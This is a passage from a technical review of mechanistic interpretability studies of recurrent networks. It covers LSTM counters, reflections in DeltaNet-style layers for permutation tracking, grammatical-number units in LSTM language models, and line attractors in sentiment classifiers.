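Weiss and colleagues also report accuracy on 1,000 random test strings whose counts differ by at most a few symbols. The LSTM scored 100 per cent on the first set and 98.6 per cent on the second, while the GRU scored 87.0 and 86.9 per cent. These scores are less informative than the length limits. If each count was equally likely to be off by any whole number from −2 to 2, only 4 per cent of the test strings for the second set belonged to it, and a network that rejected every string would have scored 96 per cent.

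The recordings agree with the theory. On a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the LSTM's cell values show a clear counter, which moves steadily in one direction during the a's and back during the b's. On 100 a's, b's and c's, the LSTM trained on three letters shows the two expected counters. Some of the GRU's units may be counting within a limited range on the long string, but they become erratic around step 1,750. The GRU trained on three letters shows no recognisable pattern.

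Yet the LSTM gets the plotted string of 2,000 symbols wrong. It has a counter, but the counter is too inaccurate to give the right answer. This inaccuracy isn't visible in the plot, because an error of one step is only a thousandth of the counter's height.

The error is some evidence that the LSTM uses its counter. Beyond $n = 256$, the LSTM rejects the correct string and accepts the one with an extra b, as expected if its answer depends on a counter that is still one step short of 0 after the last matching b. But the GRU makes the same kind of mistake at smaller counts, so the mistake is evidence of counting in general rather than of the LSTM's unlimited counting.

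### Drift and a saturated read-out

The authors attribute the LSTM's errors to gates that are not fully saturated. For example, a counter might go up by 0.99 at each a but down by only 0.98 at each b. After 100 of each, it would be about one step above 0. Since the actual network was correct up to $n = 256$, its up and down steps probably differed by less than about 0.2 per cent.

A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different error. If the gate is 0.999 and the steps are otherwise perfect, the count is 95.2 instead of 100 after 100 a's, and −9.1 instead of 0 after the 100 b's that follow. The error grows roughly as $n^2(1 - f)$, so keeping it below half a step at $n = 256$ requires a forget gate above 0.99999, unless something else in the network compensates. The decay also makes the count reach 0 too early, so the network would accept strings with too few b's. The LSTM accepted strings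 with too many b's, which suggests that unequal steps were the larger problem.

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, point to a further weakness in how the network reads its counter. The classifier receives the cell value only after it has passed through tanh. In 32-bit arithmetic, the tanh of any count of 10 or more rounds to exactly 1. This saturation helps keep the gates, and therefore the counting, steady, but it gives the classifier little information about the size of the count.

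Saturation matters less when the counter works, because a correct string should end at 0, where tanh is steep, so counts of 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.76. Saturation makes the effects of drift worse. If drift has moved the final values to 5 and 6, they become 0.99991 and 0.99999, which the classifier can hardly separate.

Dave and colleagues also found that good scores can hide poor counters. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, using three kinds of incorrect string: random ones, ones within a limited number of edits of a correct string, and near misses such as one a too few and one b too many. For comparison, they left some LSTMs with random recurrent weights and trained only the classifier. They also tested a second-order RNN, which multiplies input and state values together and, in their view, has no mechanism for counting. Average accuracies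 over ten runs on $a^nb^nc^n$ were:

| Incorrect strings | Trained LSTM | Random LSTM, trained classifier | Second-order RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.28 ± 0.29 | 93.14 ± 2.53 | 99.27 ± 0.48 |
| Limited edits | 90.17 ± 15.30 | 78.60 ± 1.54 | 97.27 ± 0.35 |
| Near misses | 74.35 ± 13.23 | 74.48 ± 0.73 | 82.10 ± 3.3 |

Training the LSTM's recurrent weights did not, on average, improve its results on near misses. The best trained LSTM reached 87.49 per cent, so some runs probably learned something useful. But the proof that an LSTM can count is weak evidence of how often training will produce a counter that lasts.

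The results look worse than those of 2018 partly because the test is harder. The longest strings are more than twelve times as long as those in training, whereas Weiss and colleagues tested strings up to about two or three times the training length. Their training data also included few near misses, because they chose the counts in each incorrect string independently. This may be why their GRU passed its checks during training but accepted strings with one b too many at lengths it had been trained on.

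### Linear recurrent networks and reflections

A linear recurrent network updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding something new:

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

$A$ and $B$ may depend on the current input but not on the old state. The state $H_t$ may be a matrix. In Mamba and similar models, $A$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink each component of the state.

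DeltaNet, the basis of the Gated DeltaNet layers described earlier, has a more flexible rule:

$$H_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The key $k_t$ is a unit vector. The matrix $I - \beta k_t k_t^\top$ multiplies the part of the state along $k_t$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves everything at right angles to $k_t$ unchanged. It keeps the whole state when $\beta = 0$, erases the part along $k_t$ when $\beta = 1$ (a projection), and reverses that part when $\beta = 2$ (a reflection).

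The original DeltaNet limits β to between 0 and 1. Raising the upper limit to 2 makes reflections possible, which lets the network solve some tasks that need a state to change without fading. The simplest is parity, which means deciding whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. A network can do this by flipping the sign of a stored number each time it reads a 1.

Two reflections make a rotation. Take two-dimensional states and the keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.707, 0.707)$, which are 45 degrees apart. With $\beta = 2$, the two matrices are

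$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R_2R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first reflection takes the state (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and the second takes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Together they rotate every state by 90 degrees, twice the angle between the keys. Four rotations return the state to its starting point, so this network can count modulo 4 indefinitely.

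In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) built a network around this idea. For each input, the network applies several DeltaNet steps in a row, each with its own key, value and β. They prove that the product of the matrices from two steps can rotate the state only if both values of β are above 1, so a network that relies on such rotations should have both values above 1.

### Permutations and the rotations of a cube

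In these tasks, the network receives a sequence of permutations of the same few items and, after each one, must output the overall rearrangement so far. Siems and colleagues trained single-layer networks on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512.

Swapping two items is a reflection, and any permutation of $n$ items takes at most $n - 1$ swaps. One layer with $n - 1$ reflections per input is therefore enough, according to an earlier theorem. The trained networks sometimes needed fewer:

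| Task | Number of permutations | Reflections per input in the theorem | Reflections per input that were enough in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All permutations of three items ($S_3$) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All permutations of four items ($S_4$) | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| Half of the permutations of five items ($A_5$) | 60 | 4 | 2 |
| All permutations of five items ($S_5$) | 120 | 4 | 4 |

($A_5$ contains the permutations that take an even number of swaps.)

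The results for $S_4$ and $A_5$ surprised the authors, who explain them with geometry. A cube has four long diagonals, and each of its 24 rotations permutes them differently, so tracking permutations of four items is equivalent to tracking the cube's orientation. Any rotation in three dimensions can be made from only two reflections. The same argument applies to $A_5$, which corresponds to the rotations of a dodecahedron.

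They then examined a network trained on $S_4$ to see whether it used this solution. If it did, both values of β should be near 2, and the keys should lie in a three-dimensional space. The recorded β values can also distinguish the cube explanation from the swap explanation, because the two predict different values when two items are swapped. In the theorem's construction, a swap takes one reflection, which leaves the other β at 0. In the cube explanation, the same permutation is a half-turn, which requires both β values to be 2.

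The network had 12 heads, each with two values of β for each of the 24 permutations. In one head, both values were near 2 across the permutations. Three directions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in that head's 32-dimensional keys. No other head used both of its steps as reflections.

"Near 2" is imprecise, as "above 0.9" was for gates. In the two-dimensional example, setting both values of β to 1.9 shrinks the state by about 10 per cent per input, leaving about a millionth of it after 128 inputs. With 1.99, about 28 per cent is left. The layer rescales its output, so it may tolerate some shrinkage, but a plot of β on an axis from 0 to 2 doesn't show how long the head could keep track.

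Training didn't find every solution that the theory permits. With β limited to between 0 and 1, no network learned the task even at the training length, however many steps it took per input. Stacking layers with one reflection each should also work, since four such layers are provably enough for any of these tasks, but in practice ten were not enough for $S_5$. This failure is unsurprising because the proof relies on one layer storing a lookup table, which for $S_5$ would have about $3 \times 10^{17}$ entries.

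### Effective rank over a text

Siems and colleagues also trained language models with these layers. DeltaNet's predictions became much worse on texts longer than the 4,096 tokens used in training, while those of a DeltaProduct model with three steps per token hardly deteriorated. The researchers suspected that DeltaProduct forgets better because it can clear several directions of its state at each token.

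To test this, they recorded the effective rank of the state, which measures how many directions it spreads over. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the state matrix (its strengths along different directions) and $p_k$ is the share of $\sigma_k$ in their total, then

$$\mathrm{erank}(H) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A matrix with two equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of 2. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the effective rank is 1.38.

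The texts were series of trivia question-answer pairs, each pair starting with a special token. In some DeltaProduct heads, the effective rank rose at these tokens and then declined. In a few heads of the versions with a forget gate, the rank fell sharply after each token. In DeltaNet it kept rising well beyond the training length, and the authors attribute the poor predictions to this rise, since such states had not occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's finding that failing models forget too little supports this account.

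Still, effective rank is an indirect measure of forgetting. Scaling the whole state down by a factor of 100 leaves the effective rank unchanged, although it makes the old contents easy to overwrite. A constant effective rank could mean either that the state keeps the same information or that it replaces its contents at every question. Removing the weaker directions from DeltaNet's state whenever its effective rank exceeds the range seen in training could test the explanation. If the predictions on long texts then improve, the excess directions were causing at least part of the damage.

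### Why a predicted value is stronger evidence

The forgetting hypothesis predicted only that effective rank would behave better in DeltaProduct than in DeltaNet, and many other differences between the models could produce that result. The cube explanation predicted that two numbers would both be near the top of their range, in a head whose keys occupied three of 32 dimensions. It is hard to think of another reason why all of this would occur together. By contrast, the rising share of bistable units in Vecoven and colleagues' recording had several plausible explanations.

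The cube explanation came only after two reflections were found to be enough for $S_4$, so that result can't also count as a test of the explanation. But the values of β and the dimension of the keys seem to have been derived before they were checked, and either check could have failed.

Weiss and colleagues' prediction was less exact because their proof doesn't specify which cells should count, in which direction or by how much. They had to identify the counters by eye. Their comparison with the GRU partly makes up for this, because if the GRU had counted just as far, the LSTM's unlimited cell value could not have been the reason for its success. However, the two architectures differ in several ways, and one may be easier to train. The two versions of DeltaProduct are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the range of β.

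A proof of this kind also shows only that one solution works. The network trained on $S_4$ found a solution with fewer reflections than the theorem's, and looking only for three swaps per permutation might have led to the wrong conclusion that it wasn't using reflections. Neither study changed anything inside a trained network, so the LSTM's counting cells and the DeltaProduct head could in principle have been redundant.

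### Changing β in a trained network

A later paper, *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), supplies such an intervention for reflections. It turned the permutation task into text that resembles an interactive Python session, in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of them. The models learned by predicting the next token, as language models do. DeltaNet with the wider range of β learned the task and handled longer sessions in all five training runs. Neither DeltaNet with the original range nor a transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) did.

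Over sessions of 512 commands, many heads had β values above 1, but only one, in layer 12, consistently had values near 2. Its keys also occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head, so this head showed both signs from the earlier study.

They then took each head of layer 12 in turn and gradually reduced its range of β until the head could no longer reverse any part of its state. Accuracy fell substantially when they restricted the head they had identified, and stayed the same when they restricted any of the others. This shows that the network depends on that head's large values of β.

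The intervention gives less specific evidence about what the head does, because lowering β from 2 to 1 turns a reflection into a projection, which erases information and so would harm almost any use of the head's memory. It also weakens what the head writes, because β multiplies the new value too. A more specific test would apply one extra reflection, chosen to swap two variables, to the head's state halfway through a session. If the theory is right about the state, the model's later answers should be the ones that would be correct if the program had swapped those variables.

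The LSTM's counter can be tested just as precisely. Adding one step to the counting cell partway through the b's should make the network reject $a^nb^n$ and accept $a^nb^{n+1}$, and adding two steps should make it accept $a^nb^{n+2}$ instead. If its answers do not change, the network must be getting the count from somewhere else.

Siems and colleagues also show where this kind of tracking should fail. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half, and a print statement then shows that they are in their original order. A network that tracks probabilities starts with (1, 0), moves to (0.5, 0.5) after the possible swap, and must remove the second possibility after the print statement. That leaves (0.5, 0), which the network should rescale to (1, 0) by dividing by the total, but a linear update can't do this. If the same events recur 100 times, the stored value falls to about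 $10^{-30}$. The theory therefore predicts that the state will steadily shrink in networks that track probabilities this way, which researchers could test by recording the state.

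## Units that carry grammatical number from subject to verb

Theory predicts what a counting cell should do, but not which units of a language model should remember which feature of a sentence. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) started from behaviour instead. They removed the units of an LSTM one at a time, found two that its grammar depended on, and recorded how the gates of those two changed from word to word.

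Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained the network on English Wikipedia to predict the next word. The network has two layers of 650 units each, and units 651 to 1,300 make up the second layer.

An English verb must agree with its subject in grammatical number (singular or plural). In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb agrees with "boy" despite the distracting plural noun "cars" closer to it. Lakretz and colleagues gave the network the words before the verb and counted its answer as correct if it made "greets" more probable than "greet". They filled fixed templates with words from short lists to produce 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

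### Removing one unit at a time

For each of the 1,300 units, they fixed the unit's activation at zero and measured accuracy again. Two units in the second layer stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10 points:

| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
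| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Removing unit 776 seriously impairs subject-verb agreement only when the subject is plural, and removing unit 988 does so only when the subject is singular. Unit 776 is therefore called the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit. Removing any other unit had no comparable effect on sentences whose two nouns differ in number.

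The paper calls accuracies near 50 per cent chance level, which is misleading here. All the sentences in one row of the table have the same right answer, so a network with no information about the subject could score 0 or 100 per cent, depending on which verb form it favours. Comparing rows is more informative. Without unit 776, the network still chose the singular verb after at least 77 per cent of the "boy near the cars" sentences, but after only 22 per cent of the "boys near the cars" sentences, so it could still distinguish singular from plural subjects, presumably through unit 988. Removing both units would show how much the rest of the network retains about the subject.

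### The gates, word by word

The recordings show how the two units hold the number. For the singular unit and the sentence "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the sequence is:

1. At "boy", the forget gate drops and clears the cell's old value. The input gate opens and lets in a negative candidate value. If the subject were "boys", the input gate would stay nearly shut.
2. At "near", the forget gate rises towards 1. The input gate is closing but is not yet fully shut.
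3. At "the cars", the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0. The plural noun therefore can't overwrite the cell, whose value stays below −1.
4. After "cars", the network has to predict the verb. The output gate opens, and the unit passes on a strongly negative value. Its output weights to singular verbs are also negative, so the product raises the score of "greets".

The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. In both units, the input gate closes a step later than ideal. The paper speculates that the delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

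Each curve is an average over all the sentences in a condition. The template always puts the subject, the intervening noun and the verb at the same positions, so the averages show the effect of a word's role in the sentence. The conditions also serve as controls for one another, since changing "car" to "cars" alters only the intervening noun. The cell value stays stable in both cases. Vecoven and colleagues recorded a single denoising sequence, which did not allow this kind of comparison.

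However, the network only has to hold the number for a few words. A forget gate of 0.9 would leave 73 per cent of the value after three steps, so these recordings can't distinguish fading from persistent memory.

The recordings would have been much weaker evidence without the ablation. Ten other units in the second layer also track grammatical number and have output weights that separate singular from plural verbs, yet removing any one of them has no comparable effect. Among 1,300 units, some are also likely to have curves that resemble number tracking by chance. The units here were chosen for their effect on the network's behaviour rather than for the shape of their curves.

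The recordings also provide evidence that the unit stores the number itself, which the ablation does not. Setting a unit's output to zero doesn't erase its cell, so the ablation shows only that the verb depends on what the unit passes on. Another unit could have held the number and transferred it just before the verb. The gates make this unlikely, because almost nothing new can enter the cell while the input gate is near 0.

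### The syntax unit

The gates have to open and close at the right words, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a linear regression, similar to a diagnostic classifier, to predict each word's depth, the number of phrases still open at that word, from the hidden values. They chose the words so that depth did not simply increase with position. On new sentences, the regression explained about 85 per cent of the variation in depth.

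A small group of units had unusually large weights in the regression. Removing the whole group reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size did. The difference was clear for "the boy near the cars" (p < 0.001) but borderline for "the boys near the car" (p = 0.052).

One of these units, 1150, has an easily readable pattern. Its cell value rises between the subject and the main verb and drops straight afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the number units are also exceptionally strong. The authors scaled each incoming weight by the sending unit's maximum activity and expressed it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average:

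| Connection | To the forget gate | To the input gate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1150 to 776 | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| From 1150 to 988 | 11.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150's activity is positive until the main verb, so these connections push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. The paper calls this activity a "remember flag".

It is less certain that unit 1150 controls the gates of the number units, 776 and 988. The weights and the timing show that it could, but the study did not record how those gates behaved with unit 1150 removed. In the sweep over all 1,300 units, removing 1150 alone was much less damaging than removing a number unit. If it were the only control, the number units should have lost or overwritten the number without it, so other units probably contribute.

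### Agreement over short distances

Removing any single unit makes little difference when the verb follows its subject directly or after one or two adverbs. A linear classifier was trained to decode the number at the subject from all units except 776 and 988, and then applied to later words, to find out where the number is held in these cases. It worked fairly well up to the second "the". At a second noun of the opposite number, it ranked nearly all sentences the wrong way round. The other units had switched to the number of the latest noun, since the classifier's answers would have been random if they had only lost the subject's number.

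Removing the ten units mentioned above together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. A search that removes one unit at a time would miss them, because the others make up for the loss. A unit may therefore still be part of the mechanism even if removing it alone has no effect.

These short-range units may also explain some of the intact network's errors. The number units almost always held the right value even when the network chose the wrong verb, so the short-range signal may have outweighed theirs.

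They may also explain why removing unit 988 does little harm in "the boy near the car", where the nearest noun has the same number as the subject. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found another possible reason when they split the same network's verb scores into contributions from individual words and from the weights alone. The scores of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject and those of singular verbs much less, as if singular were a built-in default. Such a default could be enough to produce the right verb in "the boy near the car", but not in "the boy near the cars", where "cars" favours the plural.

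Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, disagree that units 776 and 988 matter only over long distances. They used gradients to trace how the subject's number affects the verb along different routes through the network, and found that these two units had the most influence even when the verb came right after the subject. The two findings are compatible, because a unit can contribute to an answer that the network would also get right without it.

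### Twenty Italian networks

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the search in 20 LSTMs trained on Italian, which differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English units. In seven of those 19, the unit stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. In the other 12, it responded to only one of the two.

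The Italian network trained by Gulordava's group had a less concentrated memory of grammatical number than the English network. Removing any single unit did not bring accuracy down to 50 per cent. Removing the most important unit, 815, reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects followed by a singular noun.

Then removing units in groups, starting with those with the largest individual effects, reduced average accuracy for the same kind of sentence to about 50 per cent after two removals and eventually to about 10 per cent, so the networks chose the singular verb for most plural subjects. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives also depended on few units, with average accuracy falling below 60 per cent after three removals.

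### A prediction about nested sentences

If so few units can carry number over a distance, the network should make errors when it has to track the number of two subjects at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with Italian versions of sentences such as "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The long-range units have to hold the number of "boy" until "knows", so the number of "farmer" depends on the short-range units, where "fathers" overwrites it. The network should therefore do well on "knows" and badly on "watches", although "boy" is much further from its verb than "farmer" is.

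They predicted no such difficulty when one subject reaches its verb before the next subject appears, as in "the boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters". They tested networks and also 61 native Italian speakers, who read sentences one word at a time and reported violations. The authors counted missed agreement violations as errors.

| Verb tested | Prediction for the network | Result for the network | Result for people |
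|---|---|---|---|
| Second verb, clauses in succession | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Outer verb, nested clauses | Good | Better than chance | Fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Inner verb, nested, directly after its subject | None | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Inner verb, nested, after an intervening noun | Poor | Worse than chance if the subjects differ in number | Slightly better than chance |

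The predictions held for the network. For people, the inner verb was harder than the outer one, as predicted. The intervening noun was also predicted to make the inner verb harder when the two subjects differed in number. People did make more errors with the intervening noun, but the predicted effect was not significant. The human results therefore only partly support the idea that people rely on a similarly small set of units.

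The network's failure fits the proposed mechanism well. Recordings showed that unit 815 kept the outer subject's number throughout the inner clause, so the unit was not available to carry the inner subject's number.

However, other mechanisms can produce the same failure. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, which has no LSTM cells. All four did well when the inner verb directly followed its subject. When another noun came between them, all four fell below chance if the inner subject was singular and both the outer subject and the intervening noun were plural. The English LSTM also failed in this case, and when singular and plural were swapped. In both cases, the outer subject and the intervening noun favour the same wrong verb form, so the errors alone don't show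 which of the two was responsible.

The prediction also assumed that the long-range units could hold only one grammatical number at a time, which isn't true of every LSTM. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on an artificial language with deeply nested sentences. In one LSTM, a single unit carried the numbers of three nouns at once, as larger and smaller differences in its value. The limit in the Italian networks therefore seems to result from what they learned rather than from the capacity of an LSTM unit.

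### Objections to removing single units

A common criticism is that zero is an arbitrary replacement value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers five alternatives, including the unit's average value and its value on another input.

The criticism matters here because the singular unit stores little when the subject is plural. Setting it to zero therefore changes almost nothing for plural subjects but removes the signal for singular ones. This could be why removing each unit harmed agreement for only one number, whereas Lu and colleagues found that both units influenced agreement for both numbers.

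However, the two units are important regardless of this choice. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used gradient descent to search the same English network for a few units, and values to give them, that would reverse the verb's number. The search selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44 per cent of them. Unit 776 was set to −1.00 to change the number in one direction and to 0.52 to change it in the other. On average, changing about three units reversed the verb's number in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

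This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which general disruption could also cause. De Cao and colleagues penalised changes to the network's other predictions, so the intervention had to affect number fairly specifically.

Removing units one at a time also misses units that can replace one another, but testing every pair of 1,300 units would take 844,350 runs. The Italian study's group removals only partly solve this, because two units that fully compensate for each other would both rank low when removed singly. De Cao and colleagues search over units jointly, and their search regularly selected two first-layer units that the original sweep had not identified.

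The ablation also lasts for the whole sentence, so it doesn't show when a unit matters. De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, and reversed the verb's number in about 89 per cent of sentences by changing five units, all in the first layer. They suggest that these units write the number into memory elsewhere. Unit 776 was not among the five, but the intervention could hardly have selected it, because changing a unit's hidden value for one step leaves its cell value in place.

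Lu and colleagues also tested timing by replacing, at a single word, the candidate values in both layers with their averages. Doing this at the subject reduced average accuracy from 87 to 51 per cent, which is unsurprising because it removes much of what the network receives about the subject. Doing it at the intervening noun raised accuracy to 93 per cent, which is more informative because it shows that information entering at that noun was causing errors.

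More recent work on larger models usually removes units in groups. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven transformer language models and 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The selected units still had a larger effect than random ones when the researchers used averages instead of zeros.

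The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. One per cent of these models' units is roughly 700 to 1,300, so the experiment doesn't show whether any single unit matters as much as unit 776 or unit 988. Selecting units one by one can also miss a feature that lies along a direction across many units, none of which responds strongly on its own.

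## A line of stable states in sentiment classifiers: when the mechanism lies across units

In the English network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, two of the 1,300 units carried grammatical number over a distance. A network can instead store a quantity along a direction that spans many units. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found this in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). These networks store a running estimate of a review's sentiment as a position along a line of nearly stable states, called a line attractor. Positive words move the state one way along the line and negative words move it the other way. Between such words, the state stays roughly where it is.

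### Two units that add up their input together

A network of two linear units shows how a pair can do what neither unit seems to do. Suppose each word has a sentiment $x$ and an irrelevant property $y$, such as how formal it is, and the units follow the rule

$$h_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} x_t + y_t \\ x_t - y_t \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from zero, six words might produce these values:

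| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Average of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −5 | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 |

Each unit mostly follows $y$, and with a self-weight of 0.5 it would lose half its value at every step on its own. But the average of the two units is exactly the running total of $x$.

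The matrix has eigenvalues 1, for the part the two units have in common, and 0, for the difference between them. The common part therefore persists, and the difference disappears after one step. With no input, every state in which the two units are equal is a fixed point, and these states form a line.

The right eigenvector, (1, 1), is the persistent direction, in which the network stores the total. The left eigenvector, (0.5, 0.5), gives the part of each input that the network keeps. Here that part is $0.5(x + y) + 0.5(x - y) = x$, so $y$ has no lasting effect.

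Spreading the total over more units makes it harder to find by ablation. In a version with 100 units and all recurrent weights at 0.01, removing one unit lowers the eigenvalue from 1 to 0.99, which still gives the total a half-life of 69 steps. Removing any ten units lowers it to 0.9 and the half-life to under seven steps. Removing one unit at a time could therefore fail to reveal this memory if the test texts are short.

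Unlike a bistable unit, a line attractor can hold a graded value. But nothing corrects movement along the line, so noise in that direction accumulates. The weights also have to be precise. If all four weights in the two-unit network were 0.49, the total would halve every 34 steps. A trained network will therefore probably have only an approximate line attractor.

### Finding the line in a trained network

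Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four architectures: LSTMs, GRUs, simple RNNs and update gate RNNs, which have a single gate. They trained each on 500,000 Yelp reviews, on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. They analysed the best network for each combination as follows:

1. Run the network on reviews and sample some of the states it passes through.
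2. From each sampled state, use gradient descent to find a nearby state that barely changes when the input is zero. This step adjusts the state $h$ and leaves the weights alone. It minimises $q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$, where $F$ is the update rule and $N$ is the number of units. Count the result as a fixed point $h^*$ if $q$ is below $10^{-8}$.
3. At each fixed point, compute how a small change in the old state or in the input affects the new state. The two resulting matrices, $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ and $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$, give a linear approximation of the network near that point:

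$$h_t - h^* \approx J^{\mathrm{rec}}(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\mathrm{inp}}x_t$$

4. Convert each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ into a time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$. If the eigenvalue's size is below 1, this is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to 37 per cent.
5. Take the slowest direction and its left eigenvector $\ell_1$, and compute $\ell_1^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}}x$ for individual words. This is the distance that each word moves the state along the slow direction.

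The search produced about 500 points for each architecture. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the weights of the output layer. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the network's states over 1,000 test reviews. Before training, the states were spread over many more directions.

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Over the length of an average Yelp review, about 175 words, the slowest direction keeps 84 per cent of a displacement, while one with a time constant of 100 words keeps 17 per cent. Displacements along most of the other directions decay much faster, so the slowest one is the natural place to store the verdict.

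The effects of individual words also agreed with the hypothesis. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along the line, and neutral words hardly moved it. The researchers had sorted the words using a separate bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a fixed score for each word. Because the sorting did not depend on the network, the prediction could have failed.

They found nearly the same arrangement across architectures and datasets. One exception was the simple RNN trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

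| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Simple RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The bag-of-words classifier adds up word scores, and a line attractor does roughly the same, so it makes sense that the classifier did nearly as well as the networks, or better.

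### A linear stand-in for the network

If the line explains how the network works, the linear approximation should be able to replace the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this by computing each new state twice, once with the real LSTM and once with the approximation at the nearest fixed point. The two results differed by about 10 per cent of the state's size.

One word usually changes the state only a little, so predicting no change at all might also give a small error. When the approximation had to continue from its own previous states, its errors accumulated, its path diverged from the LSTM's, and it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the accumulated errors rather than the limits of linear models.

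The test therefore supports the line as a description of single steps, but it doesn't show that the line produces the network's answers over a whole review. The output layer provides better evidence for that, because it computes the answer from the final state and its weights point along the line. The final position on the line therefore largely determines the answer. It is less certain that the early words' contribution stayed on the line throughout. The time constants suggest that it did, but they come from the same linear approximation.

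The 2019 study did not intervene on the line. One test would be to move the state along the line halfway through a review, as far as three positive words would move it, and check whether the final score rises accordingly. A push of the same size in a direction that decays quickly should barely change the final score.

### Why "not bad" leaves the line

A running total of word scores can't explain why word order matters. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of Yelp reviews and found that a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words classifier. So they looked for words that change the effect of the words after them.

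Modifiers such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it returns over the next five to ten steps. Until it returns, the network responds differently to input. After "not", for example, a negative word shifts the verdict less towards negative, or even shifts it towards positive. Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance among the states that modifiers produced.

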